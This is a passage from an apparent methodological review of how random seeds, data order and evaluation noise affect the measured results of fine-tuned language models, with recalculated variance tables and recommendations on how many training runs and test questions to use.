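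*Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (2026) applies a smaller version of this design to fine-tuning. It examines methods for choosing which examples to label. Measures of the data's diversity and informativeness did not explain why some fine-tuned translation models did better than others, so the study drew ten subsets of the data, trained on each with ten seeds that shuffled it differently, and calculated the proportion of the variance that came from ordering. It reports a large variance from shuffling alone. Working with variances avoids the problem of averaged standard deviations, and training 100 models takes far less compute than training 1,000. But ten subsets give only a rough estimate of how much subsets differ, and if the seed controlled anything besides the order, some of the measured effect comes from that.

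Owen's method of comparing pairs of runs also saves computation. In one version that Puy and colleagues describe, the researcher trains a model at N random joint configurations, then returns to each configuration and changes one factor at a time. With k factors, this takes N(k + 1) runs. Puy and colleagues tested eight formulas for the total-order index on a wide range of artificial functions. Jansen's formula, which uses the squared differences within these pairs, was among the best.

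With four factors and 1,000 starting configurations, the design takes 5,000 runs, as many as Pecher and colleagues used for each model and dataset. But it covers 1,000 configurations of the other factors instead of 100, and it estimates variances directly. With 50 starting configurations, it takes 250 runs and would estimate each factor's standard deviation to within about 10% if the scores were normally distributed and similarly spread everywhere. RoBERTa's results on CoLA clearly did not meet those conditions, and with only 50 pairs a researcher could easily miss most of the failures.

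## Whether the effects of separate sources can be told apart

If the effects of the factors add up, fixing the data order removes the share of the variance attributed to it, say 30%. If the factors interact, several of them share the same variance, and fixing one may remove almost none of it. Two of the BERT experiments by Pecher and colleagues show how much the effect of fixing a factor can differ from task to task.

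### BERT on SST-2 and SNIPS

On SST-2, varying any one of the four factors gave, on average, 85 to 97% of the overall standard deviation. Squaring these figures, and those for SNIPS, turns them into shares of the variance:

| Factor varied | SST-2, published | SST-2, recalculated | SNIPS, published | SNIPS, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of labelled examples | 91% | 94% | 77% | 85% |
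| Data split | 93% | 99% | 83% | 101% |
| Initial weights | 73% | 88% | 31% | 42% |
| Data order | 77% | 93% | 26% | 34% |
| Sum, before rounding | 335% | 374% | 216% | 262% |

The published columns use the contributed standard deviations, which understate the variance. The recalculated columns use each experiment's own 1,000 runs. They are calculated by subtracting the variance of the row averages from the total variance and correcting for having only ten runs per row. The 101% is due to estimation error.

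(The misprinted SNIPS figures mentioned earlier add up to only 87%, which would wrongly suggest that there are almost no interactions.)

In these sums, variance that depends on one factor counts once, variance that depends on two counts twice, and so on. The sum of 374% for SST-2 means that the variance depends on an average of 3.7 of the four factors, so nearly three-quarters of it must depend on all four at once. Any rounding noise would also count four times, but deterministic settings should leave little of it.

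It therefore makes little sense to ask which factor caused the spread on SST-2. In the data-split experiment, the row averages, each taken over ten splits, had a standard deviation of 0.36 points. Chance alone would give about 0.35, because runs within a row varied by about 1.1 points. Changing the labelled examples, the initial weights and the data order together had almost no effect on the average. So although the initial weights are involved in 88% of the variance, using the same initial weights in every run would reduce the variance by a few per cent at most, on average.

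On SNIPS, initial weights are involved in 42% of the variance and data order in 34%, so their effects could be entirely separate. The effects of the data split and the choice of labelled examples overlap almost completely. Together, these two factors determine which examples the model is trained on and which it is tested on.

A researcher could reasonably conclude that the data affects SNIPS scores more than initial weights or data order do, but not that the split matters more than the selection. The scores also don't show that different training data produces better or worse models, because evaluation noise alone could account for nearly all of the spread.

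### When any small change is enough

A simple model describes both tasks fairly well. In it, any change to a run, however trivial, redraws the random effects that account for a share C of the total variance, and any change to the data redraws the rest as well. Varying only the initial weights or only the data order then produces a share C of the variance, while varying only the split or only the selection produces all of it. The four shares should therefore add up to 2 + 2C.

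Averaging the recalculated shares for initial weights and data order gives a C of about 90% on SST-2 and 38% on SNIPS. The predicted sums are then 380% and 276%, close to the 374% and 262% in the table. If the model is right, nobody can divide C among the factors, because varying any one of them can redraw all of it.

Outside fine-tuning, Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained small networks from scratch and varied one source of randomness at a time. All the sources produced similar amounts of variation between models, and changing a single bit of the initial weights produced almost as much. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, found a similar sensitivity in image classifiers, but also found that the models' scores would differ much less on an unlimited supply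 of new images than on one test set. So a tiny change may mostly alter which test items a model gets wrong.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* cites both studies to explain its results, which also come from training from scratch. Varying only the initial weights gave 86% of the variance in loss that came from varying both seeds, and varying only the data order gave 77%. If these figures were exact, at least 63% of the variance would have to involve both seeds together. But with five runs per condition, the ratio of two variances can be wrong by a factor of nearly ten in either direction, so the effects of the two seeds may still simply add.

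The paper's experiment with ensembles is more convincing. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models, which helps only if they make different errors. Ensembles whose members differed only in initial weights, or only in data order, got most of the benefit of varying both, so varying either one is evidently enough to make the models' predictions differ. Rounding noise is unlikely to explain these differences, because most of the runs used hardware set up to produce bit-for-bit identical results when a run is repeated.

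The pattern also appears in somewhat larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Substantial variance remained when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights varied.

Fine-tuning could be less sensitive to small perturbations because it starts from trained weights. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that extremely small perturbations during an early "chaotic" phase reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this effect fades rapidly as training continues. If a pretrained model is past that phase, C should be small.

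That clearly wasn't so for BERT on SST-2. One possible reason is that the new output layer starts from random values. Another is that the runs were very short. With 800 training examples, batches of eight and five passes through the data, BERT took at most 500 steps on SST-2. It took up to twice as many on SNIPS, where C was smaller, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways to show whether the length of the runs was the reason.

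### What a full grid recovers

The repeated fixed protocol combines a factor's own effect and its interactions into one figure. A researcher can separate them by training with every combination of seeds for two factors and analysing the results.

The best-known example in fine-tuning is *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), in which Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times. They used a grid of 25 sets of initial weights by 25 data orders on each of MRPC, RTE and CoLA (625 runs per dataset), and a 15 by 15 grid on SST-2. Runs in the same row share initial weights and runs in the same column share a data order, so the same runs measure the effects of both factors. Pecher and colleagues needed a separate table of runs for each factor.

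Dodge and colleagues found that initial weights and data order contributed comparable amounts of variance, and that some initial weights did well on all four tasks. Initial weights can be compared across these tasks because each task has two classes, so the same seed can give the new output layer the same starting weights every time. Averaging each row's standard deviation could have shown the comparable variances, but not the good initial weights, because the average discards which ones scored well. With 25 sets of initial weights, a few will look good on one task by luck, so doing well across several tasks is stronger evidence that a set is good.

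This is hard to reconcile with the recalculated SST-2 figures, where initial weights had almost no effect of their own. But Dodge and colleagues trained on the same examples throughout each grid, while Pecher and colleagues kept changing them. This difference matters because initial weights that suit one training set may not suit another.

The separation works by comparing averages with what the interaction alone would produce. For a grid with a rows, b columns and one run in each cell, the expected values are

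row mean square = b × V(rows) + V(interaction) + V(noise)

column mean square = a × V(columns) + V(interaction) + V(noise)

residual mean square = V(interaction) + V(noise)

A mean square is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent comparisons in that sum. Subtracting the residual mean square from the row mean square and dividing by b gives an estimate of V(rows).

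In the made-up grid of nine runs, the sums of squares were 96 for the data samples, 10.67 for the orders and 69.33 for the interaction. Dividing by 2, 2 and 4 degrees of freedom gives mean squares of 48, 5.33 and 17.33. The estimated variance is therefore (48 − 17.33)/3, or 10.2, for the samples alone and (5.33 − 17.33)/3, or −4, for the orders alone. A variance can't be negative, so the sensible estimate for the orders is zero.

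If these samples and orders stand in for many others, the grid gives no evidence that any data order is better in general. Data order's own effect seemed to be 6% of the total, but each order's average covers only three samples, and the interaction alone would usually produce a larger difference between those averages by chance. Averaging the variances within rows gives 13.33 for data order, but all of this comes from the interaction, because the figure is the sum of −4 for order's own effect and 17.33 for the interaction.

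Repeating some cells with the same seeds would separate the interaction between initial weights and data order from the noise. But if training is fully deterministic, the repeats will be identical and the whole residual will count as interaction. Repeating the cells with one bit of the initial weights changed would be more informative. If the scores then vary as much as the residual, the apparent interaction is mostly sensitivity to trivial changes, and there is no point in looking for combinations of weights and order that work well together.

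### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates the same components by fitting all the scores at once. It gives each method being compared its own unknown average, called a fixed effect. It treats seeds, data samples and other sources of variation as random effects, which it assumes are drawn from normal distributions, and it estimates the variance of each distribution. Unlike the subtraction above, it handles missing runs easily, and it can use the score on every test item instead of one average per run.

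Hagmann and colleagues applied such a model to BART, a language model fine-tuned to summarise news articles. They fine-tuned BART with R3F, a method that adds noise to the inputs and penalises changes in the output. They trained every combination of three penalty strengths, two kinds of noise and five seeds, for 30 configurations. They scored the summaries with Rouge-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

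With the best settings for each, R3F beat ordinary fine-tuning by 44.41 to 44.09. Across the whole grid, it lost by 42.21 to 44.15. The model of the variance shows why:

| Source | Share of variance | Standard deviation, in Rouge-1 points |
|---|---|---|
| Article being summarised | 55.8% | 9.6 |
| Penalty strength | 15.0% | 5.0 |
| Seed | 0.7% | 1.1 |
| Kind of noise | 0.3% | 0.7 |
| Residual | 27.1% | 6.8 |

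The seed accounts for less than 1% of the variance between scores on single articles, but its effect can still be large enough to decide a comparison between models. Hagmann and colleagues call its contribution negligible, and it is small compared with that of the penalty strength. However, much of the variance comes from some articles being harder than others, and this difficulty cancels out when models are compared because they are all scored on the same articles. The seed's standard deviation, the square root of its variance, is about 1.1 points, more than three times R3F's winning margin of 0.32.

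The 1.1 is uncertain because it comes from only five seeds and the fitted model has no term for an interaction between seed and penalty strength. If a few seeds did badly at only one strength, part of that would be counted as an effect of the seed and the rest as residual. The framework allows interaction terms, and Hagmann and colleagues used it to show that the effect of the penalty depends on how easy an article is to read. The penalty's 15% also depends on the three values in the grid, which span a hundredfold range.

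*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) fits a mixed-effects model with every interaction to simulated ratings by language models. Repeated runs of a single configuration agreed very well, with a reliability coefficient of at least 0.91. But the largest source of error in the full model was disagreement between language models about particular responses, which accounted for 9.5% of the variance and could not have been detected by repeating one configuration.

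Its intervals also show how imprecise variance estimates from a small grid can be. The estimated variance in how severely the models rate was 0.077, with a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136, because there were only three models. For normally distributed effects, a variance estimated directly from n levels has a relative error of about √(2/(n − 1)), which is 100% with three levels and 29% with 25. This error depends on the number of levels, so more runs at the same three would not reduce it.

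An incomplete grid, in which some methods are used only with some models, can also make effects impossible to separate. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning for Bashkir, attributes 73% of the variance in perplexity (how poorly a model predicts text) to the adaptation method, 54% to the model and 13% to the seed. The study used full fine-tuning only on the GPT-2 models and QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the original weights, only on the larger ones. Any difference between these two methods is therefore also a difference between the models, and no statistical analysis can separate them. The shares add up to 140% because of this overlap, not because of interactions. In a complete, balanced grid, shares calculated this way can't add up to more than 100%.

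### Grids on larger models

Each added factor multiplies the number of runs a complete grid needs, which makes complete grids harder to run for larger models. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), a study of pretraining on Arabic and a second language, has a complete grid of 175 runs for models with 150 million parameters, but only partial grids for models with 380 million or more. In the complete grid, the amount of Arabic data explained 58% of the variance in loss, the learning rate explained 4%, and their interaction explained 37%. The learning rate was therefore involved in 41% of the variance, far more than its own effect suggests. Both factors are settings that researchers choose, not seeds, so the result doesn't show how strongly seeds interact.

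*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* crossed random factors, for example in a ten-by-ten grid of pretraining seeds, but in a small synthetic model. For its seven pretrained models and fourteen fine-tuning seeds, it used a one-way decomposition, which combines the fine-tuning seed's own effect and its interaction with the pretrained model in the remaining 10% of the variance. If all seven models used the same fourteen seeds, the existing scores would be enough to separate them.

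The same study fine-tuned ten versions of the language model Pythia-410M, which its developers had pretrained with different seeds. Accuracy on two-step questions about fictional people ranged from 0.30 to 0.54, but this comparison used a single fine-tuning seed. Two of the versions were also fine-tuned with four seeds each. Their average accuracies were 0.28 and 0.37, close to the 0.30 and 0.39 from the single seed, which suggests that the differences between versions are not just due to the fine-tuning seed. Two versions are too few to estimate how much the effect of the fine-tuning seed depends on the pretraining seed.

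Pairing each of the three seeds in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* with each of three data shuffles would take nine runs of a 7-billion-parameter model per method, and would still leave only two degrees of freedom for each factor. If one seed controls both the initial weights and the data order, as in the Greek runs of Kirouane and Petrocheilos, their effects cannot be separated, however many runs are done.

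When a large grid is out of reach, it may be better to check first whether there are separate effects to measure. A researcher could train ten times with every seed fixed and one negligible change to the initial weights, then ten times with everything varied. Ten runs of each would estimate the ratio of the two standard deviations only to within a factor of about two, but that is enough to distinguish a model whose results barely change under trivial changes from one in which such changes produce nearly the whole spread.

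## How large the spread is in recent fine-tuned models

In fine-tuning studies from 2025 and 2026, the standard deviation between training seeds ranges from 0.1 to more than 30 points. Whether this spread changes a conclusion depends on how large an effect the study claims and how noisy its test is.

### Where training seeds matter most

Kirouane and Petrocheilos had compared Greek fine-tuning recipes using one run of each. When they compared three runs of one recipe that differed only in the initial LoRA weights and the data order, the scores spanned 7.7 points. This spread was larger than any difference they had measured between datasets or recipes, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written. They calculated that detecting the largest single-run difference, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting a difference of 3.2 points about 40. They describe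 the training variation as roughly twice the sampling error.

The one accuracy difference that held up was 6.9 points, from a second phase of training on a mix of examples with and without written-out reasoning. This is also less than 7.7 points, but it comes from 15 separately trained models instead of single runs (p = 0.0008).

The low-scoring run fell furthest behind on logic questions, where it scored 35.6, compared with 56.2 and 54.0 for the others. It also left out the requested answer line 41% of the time. Yet all three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length was between 132 and 152 words. Three runs were therefore far too few to compare accuracy, but possibly enough to study the language of the reasoning.

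*Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger spread between seeds. In its method, a stronger model makes small corrections to a student model's failed answers, and the student is then trained on the corrections. Three students with 8 billion parameters, trained on hard mathematics problems with different seeds, scored 74.9, 31.1 and 68.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The scores have a standard deviation of 23.7 points, while repeating the test on one trained model typically changed its score by about 0.6 points.

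The paper compares methods on MATH-500 using only the first seed. The untrained model scored 70.9%, so the method appears to gain 4.1 points and is the only one of six to improve. The average over all three seeds is 58.3%, which would be a loss of 12.6 points. The published score of 74.9% has a standard error of 0.3 points, which is correct for repeated tests of that one model. Deshmukh and colleagues themselves warn that this error doesn't cover variation between training runs, and that claims about a method have to be compared with the spread between training seeds.

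They also tested the method on a different set of problems from the same MATH collection, where it averaged 76.0% over three seeds with a standard deviation of only about 1 point. This makes the larger spread puzzling, because models that all score about 76% on one set should not range from 31 to 75% on another. Differences in training settings, answer formats or length limits, rather than the seed, may explain part of the gap.

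Wrong labels can also increase the spread between seeds. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports training Llama-2-7B to classify the sentiment of 10,000 reviews after flipping 40% of the labels. With three seeds, the accuracy on 1,000 test reviews was 95.7, 83.5 and 27.2%. With clean labels, the same seeds gave between 94.0 and 94.5%. A study with one run could therefore have reported no loss, a loss of about 11 points or a loss of about 67 points, depending on the seed. The paper's main results, which come from a fourth seed, show a loss of 9 points.

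The paper attributes the differences to the initial weights and the data order. If the flipped labels were also redrawn for each seed, differences in which labels were flipped could also be a cause. The model that scored 27.2% was well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it either tended to give the opposite label or often failed to produce a valid one.

One run would have seemed enough in a pilot study on clean data. In the main results, Llama-2 also did better with 30% wrong labels (95.1%) than with 20% (91.6%), which may well be luck, since each setting was run only once.

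The effect of fine-tuning on safety can also vary with the seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two models on two harmless datasets, using five seeds for each combination and the same data and settings across seeds. They measured the share of 440 harmful requests that each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the share ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

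This range apparently comes from tests with randomly sampled answers, so it includes both training and evaluation noise. With 440 requests, sampling would add a standard deviation of at most about 2 points to each score, and that noise alone would typically spread five scores over 4 or 5 points. The observed range of 9 points is about twice that, but some of the excess may come from selecting the largest of many ranges.

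The main finding, that fine-tuning makes models substantially more harmful, held in every case. Temperature, which controls how random the answers are, had a smaller effect. For the Llama models, a higher temperature always raised the average harmfulness, but Fraser and colleagues warn that a study with one fine-tuned model might have found otherwise, because the ranges across seeds overlap. Since they tested the same five models at both temperatures, the right test is how much each model's harmfulness changed, not whether the ranges overlap. Those changes would show how often a study of one model would reach the wrong conclusion about temperature.

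### Where evaluation noise is as large

In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own majority answers, without using correct labels. They trained and tested it on the same 83 competition problems from AMC 2023. Its score, averaged over 32 sampled answers to each problem, rose from 66.0 to 76.5.

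Three independent training runs with identical settings scored 76.4, 75.7 and 75.8, a standard deviation of 0.4 points. (The paper gives 0.3 because it divides by the number of runs rather than by the number of runs minus one.) Repeating the test with new sampling seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.2 for the trained model and 0.8 for the untrained one. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the standard deviation was 1.7 across four training runs and 1.2 across three tests of one model. The 1.7 includes sampling noise, so the training itself contributed a standard deviation of a little over 1 point.

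Training lasted about a dozen steps, so the runs may have had little chance to diverge. The choice of problems affects the measured gain far more than either kind of seed does. Resampling the 83 AMC problems gives a 95% interval for the gain of 5.8 to 15.6 points, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 points.

Evaluation noise can also look like training variation. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model on 1,023 mathematics problems with five seeds. They studied which problems remain hard, meaning the model solves them in at most 10% of attempts. They measured the agreement between two lists of hard problems by dividing the number on both lists by the number on at least one.

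With 32 attempts per problem, the agreement between models trained with different seeds was 0.751. Testing a single model twice gave an agreement of 0.798. The disagreement was therefore 0.249 with retraining and 0.202 without, so about 81% of the apparent effect of the training seed was present without any retraining. More attempts per problem would raise the agreement, and reaching 0.90 is projected to take 242. This result is about problems near a threshold and doesn't imply that average scores are equally noisy, because errors on individual problems largely cancel in an average.

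Adding seeds did not fix this either, because the number of problems kept depended on how the runs were combined. Each of the five seeds alone kept 145 to 150 problems. Keeping only problems that earned a reward in all five runs left 74, while keeping those that earned one in at least one run left 228. Chakma and colleagues recommend pooling the attempts into one estimate of each problem's difficulty instead of combining yes-or-no labels.

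### When another seed reverses the ranking

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training a model on its own solutions. STaR keeps the solutions with the correct answer, while the other method keeps those that agree with the majority. For each method, the paper reports how many problems the model lost for every problem it gained, so a ratio above 1 means the model lost more than it gained.

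With one seed and 1,163 test problems, the ratio was 0.61 for majority voting and 0.71 for STaR, which made majority voting look slightly less harmful. The difference was not statistically significant. Two more seeds, with the same data and a matched set of 175 problems, reversed it:

| Training run | STaR | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Second | 0.74 | 1.53 |
| Third | 0.45 | 1.33 |

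Accuracy followed a similar pattern. STaR gained between 5.6 and 6.9 points in every run, while majority voting gained 4.0 points in one run and lost 2.8 and 1.0 points in the other two.

Resampling the 1,163 problems had given a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.79 for majority voting. The two later ratios are far outside this interval because it was calculated for a single trained model and reflects only variation in the choice of problems.

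The smaller test set also made the later ratios noisier. If the interval widens in the usual way as the number of problems falls, the first run's 0.55 would have an interval from about 0.3 to 1.1 on 175 problems, so some of the jump to 1.53 could be evaluation noise. Comparing 1.53 with the original 0.61 would also mix the effect of changing the seed with that of changing the test problems, and changing the problems alone moved the first run's ratio from 0.61 to 0.55. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend at least three training seeds, all scored on the same problems.

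Their largest effect didn't depend on the seed. When a stronger model supplied the solutions, accuracy on 60 AIME problems rose by 13.0, 14.7 and 15.8 points in three runs, while majority voting changed it by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points. Sampling noise is too small to explain those changes, because they sampled 128 answers per problem and eleven evaluations of the untrained model all gave about 18%.

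A reinforcement-learning version of majority voting was much less stable. Its three runs used the same problems in the same order, but differed in initial weights, training order within each round and sampled answers. After one round they scored 20.8%, 0.0% and 29.5%, having started at about 18%. A study that used one run and stopped there could have reported a small gain, a collapse or a large gain. With further training, the model in every run ended up repeating itself until it hit the length limit, and only the timing of this failure differed between seeds.

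### The same accuracy with different answers

Two models can have the same score and still answer individual questions differently. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the average accuracy was 85.05% with a standard deviation of only 0.24 points. But two models gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions on average. Each was right on about half of those questions, so their accuracies were nearly equal.

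This matters to anyone who depends on a particular answer, such as a patient. It also helps explain the spread. If two models are equally good and exactly one of them is right on a share d of N test questions, chance alone should give their scores a standard deviation of about √(d/2N). For BoolQ's 3,270 test questions, that is 0.28 points, and the observed standard deviation is 0.27 after correcting the divisor, as for the AMC runs above. There is no sign that any of the five seeds produced a better model.

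On the SuperGLUE version of RTE, pairs of models disagreed on 28% of the 277 questions. By the same formula, this should give a standard deviation of about 2 points, but the observed one was 18. Some of those models must really have been worse than others, most likely because their training failed.

(The paper's own example of hidden disagreement is MRPC, where it reports that two models were both right on only 52% of the examples. That can't be correct, because two models with an average accuracy of 90.34% must both be right on at least 80.7%.)

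Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, found that accuracy varied even less between seeds. They fine-tuned a model with about 395 million parameters to choose among given options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. Four models trained on all 2,818 examples with different seeds scored between 86.8% and 86.9% on 1,065 test items. Yet pairs of these models disagreed on 9.5% of the decisions.

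The four seeds' overall scores are probably this close partly by luck. The formula gives a standard deviation of up to 0.7 points, compared with the observed 0.08. Scores on the test's seven individual tasks had standard deviations between 0.6 and 2.3 points across the same seeds. If the tasks varied independently, the overall score would have a standard deviation of about 0.8. A fifth seed's score could easily differ from the first four by more than their spread suggests.

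### More training runs or more test questions?

Suppose a researcher compares the average of k fine-tuned models with an untrained model on N questions. Ignoring noise specific to one model's answer to one question, the variance of the measured gain is roughly

T/k + Q/N

where T is the variance between training runs and Q is the variance of the gain between questions. More runs shrink only the first term, and more questions shrink only the second. The following standard deviations, in percentage points, show which term is larger for one run on each study's test:

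| Study and condition | Between training runs | From the choice of questions |
|---|---|---|
| *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, 40% wrong labels | 36.5 (3 runs) | 1.5 |
| Same study, clean labels | 0.3 (3 runs) | 0.7 |
| Deshmukh and colleagues, MATH-500 | 23.7 (3 runs) | 2.2 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos, Greek questions | 4.4 (3 runs) | 1.7 |
| Khan and Misri, 564 training examples | 1.6 (2 runs) | 1.2 |
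| Same study, 2,818 training examples | 0.1 (4 runs) | 1.0 |
| Gkountouras and colleagues, AMC | 0.4 (3 runs) | 2.5 |

(The last column gives the error of a single score, except in the final row, where it is the error of the gain over the untrained model. The error of a gain measured on the same questions can be larger or smaller than that of a score.)

For MATH-500, a second training run would cut the variance from about 567 to 286, while another 500 questions would cut it only to about 564. For AMC, a second run would reduce the variance from 6.4 to 6.3, while another 83 problems would roughly halve it. (That method trains on the problems it is tested on, so the new problems would need a new training run as well.)

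In the two rows from Khan and Misri, the training seed and the test set contributed similar amounts of noise with a fifth of the data, but the test set contributed more with all of it. Label errors had a much larger effect on Llama-2. A researcher who plans to use little data or unreliable labels should therefore measure the seed spread under those conditions, not with the easiest version of the task.

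In the study by Xu and colleagues, sampling answers cost more than training. Each of the three main experiments on 1,163 problems cost about $490, including 128 answers per problem at four checkpoints. The four extra runs, which changed the ranking, used the smaller set and cost about $70 each. One large evaluation therefore cost as much as almost seven additional training runs with a smaller evaluation.

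Sampling more answers to the same questions is a third option, but it removes only the randomness in the answers. It would help Chakma and colleagues identify hard problems reliably, but it wouldn't show how a method would do on other problems or with another training seed.

### How uncertain a spread from three runs is

Deciding how to spend the compute requires an estimate of the spread, and most of those in the table come from three runs. If scores are normally distributed, multiplying the observed standard deviation by these factors gives its 95% confidence interval:

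| Runs | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 31.9 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.5 |

The true spread for AMC, estimated at 0.4 points, could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.4 points, and the upper end is about as large as the error from the choice of problems. For MATH-500, even the lower end is 12 points, so three runs are enough to show that training variation is larger than the error from the choice of problems, assuming the three models differed only in their seeds. The two runs with 564 examples in Khan and Misri's study give an interval from 0.7 to 51 points, which is too wide to support a conclusion.

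Comparing two spreads is even harder. With three runs on each side, one standard deviation must be more than six times the other for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The AMC and AIME results are therefore compatible with training noise somewhat larger or smaller than evaluation noise.

These intervals are also based on the assumption that no run fails outright. In an experiment by Deshmukh and colleagues on using software tools, a reinforcement-learning baseline had an average accuracy of 0.140 with a standard error of 0.140 over three seeds. Because accuracy can't be negative, the standard error of three scores can equal their average only if two of them are zero. So two of the models had lost the ability completely, and the third scored about 0.42, half the untrained model's score. Reading "0.140 ± 0.140" as ordinary scatter would wrongly suggest three mediocre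 models.

Failures can also be missing from a small sample. If one run in ten fails, three runs will include no failure 73% of the time, and their standard deviation will describe only the successful runs. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

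## What reporting standards and audits ask for

Readers can judge the spread across runs only if the author reports how many runs there were, what changed between them and whether any failed. Many authors omit some of this, and researchers disagree about the purpose of running several seeds.

### Safe and risky uses of a seed

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, sorts the uses of seeds in language research into three safe ones and two risky ones, and counts how often each appears in 85 articles:

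| Use | What the researcher does | Verdict | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model selection | Trains with several seeds and keeps the best model | Safe | 12 |
| Ensemble | Trains with several seeds and lets the models vote | Safe | 13 |
| Sensitivity analysis | Shows how much the results move when the seed changes | Safe | 12 |
| Single fixed seed | Uses one seed throughout, often for "reproducibility" | Risky | 24 |
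| Performance comparison | Compares two methods' scores, varying only the seed | Risky | 24 |

Bethard gives two reasons against using a single fixed seed. Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee that others can repeat the result, because the same software can give different results from the same seed. It also leaves the seed untuned, so the score underestimates what the model could achieve. The second reason matters only to someone who wants the best achievable score. A single run gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the average score, and it doesn't show how large the noise is.

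The other risky use is comparing methods by varying only the seed, which many researchers would call good practice. Bethard argues that if the goal is to compare the best model each method can produce, most of the seeds just add worse models to the comparison. If the goal is to compare everything the two methods might produce, varying only the seed covers "a small biased slice", because the other hyperparameters could vary too. (Bethard makes an exception for systems in which the user can't vary anything else.) Runs that vary only the seed are safe if the author concludes only that a method is sensitive to its seed.

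For the first goal, Bethard recommends tuning the seed and then resampling the test set to get a distribution of scores for each winning model. This is sound for comparing two finished models, but it doesn't account for variation from retraining. Xu and colleagues calculated such an interval for majority voting, and their next two training runs scored far outside it.

For the second goal, Bethard recommends sampling all the hyperparameters. The result depends on how many bad settings the sampled range includes. R3F, for instance, beat ordinary fine-tuning at its best settings but did worse when Hagmann and colleagues averaged over their whole grid. Bouthillier and colleagues avoid this problem by repeating the hyperparameter search and keeping the best settings from each search.

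Putting both risky uses in one class also seems harsh. A comparison over five seeds misses much of the variation but still shows some training noise, whereas a single seed shows none.

### How solid the count is

In June 2021, Bethard searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language processing, for articles containing both "random seed" and "neural network". The site showed at most 100 results. Bethard removed those that weren't articles or didn't use the seed to initialise a network, and read the remaining 85, published between 2015 and 2021.

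The two risky uses account for 48 of the 85 articles, or 56%. Even if the articles were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 46% to 67%, so the true share could be below half. But the search probably missed many risky papers, because authors who never mention a seed are likely to have used just one. Bethard calls the estimate conservative for this reason. One person sorted all the articles and arbitrarily chose a single category for the few that fitted several.

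In most years, risky uses were about as common as safe ones, with no sign of improvement.

### Should researchers tune the seed?

Bethard argues that the seed is a hyperparameter like the learning rate, so researchers should tune it the same way, by trying several seeds and keeping the one that does best on validation data. Dodge and colleagues found that simpler models with tuned seeds beat the published results of more complex models on several tasks.

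The objection to choosing a seed by its score is that this rewards luck. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, question whether it is reasonable to choose a seed after seeing validation or test results, when nobody knows whether the same seed will work in practical use. A good learning rate often suits similar datasets, but there is little reason to expect this of a seed. Bethard concedes that nobody can explain intuitively why one seed should be better than another. Zhou and colleagues compared five seeds, including the popular 42, to find a generally good one, but none was consistently best across their 13 tasks.

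Picking the best run also favours noisy methods. With normally distributed scores, the best of three runs averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten averages 1.54. If two methods have the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 3 points, the best of ten runs will be about 3 points higher on average for the noisier method.

Whether the best seed's lead is real depends on what caused the spread in scores. On BoolQ, chance differences in which questions each model got right could explain all the variation between Zhou and colleagues' seeds, so the best seed would probably do no better than the others on new questions. On the SuperGLUE version of RTE, some runs had probably failed, and choosing a seed by validation score would have avoided them.

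Tuning the seed makes sense for someone who will deploy the chosen model, because they keep the trained weights. But a score from a tuned seed is poor evidence for a method, since the next user will have different data and must repeat the search. Authors who tune the seed should report how many seeds they tried, which data they used to choose among them, and the average score as well as the best.

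### What authors leave out

Of the 415 papers surveyed by Pecher and colleagues, 254 only acknowledge the effects of randomness, typically by reporting one value aggregated over several runs. Papers that investigated randomness used 3, 5, 40, 41, 86, 100 or 1,000 runs, often without explaining the choice. Almost none had a rule for deciding how many runs were enough, except to try every possible configuration when there were only a few.

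According to the survey, papers that propose ways to reduce the variance also usually compare single aggregated values from a few runs, sometimes just one, without giving a standard deviation or confidence interval.

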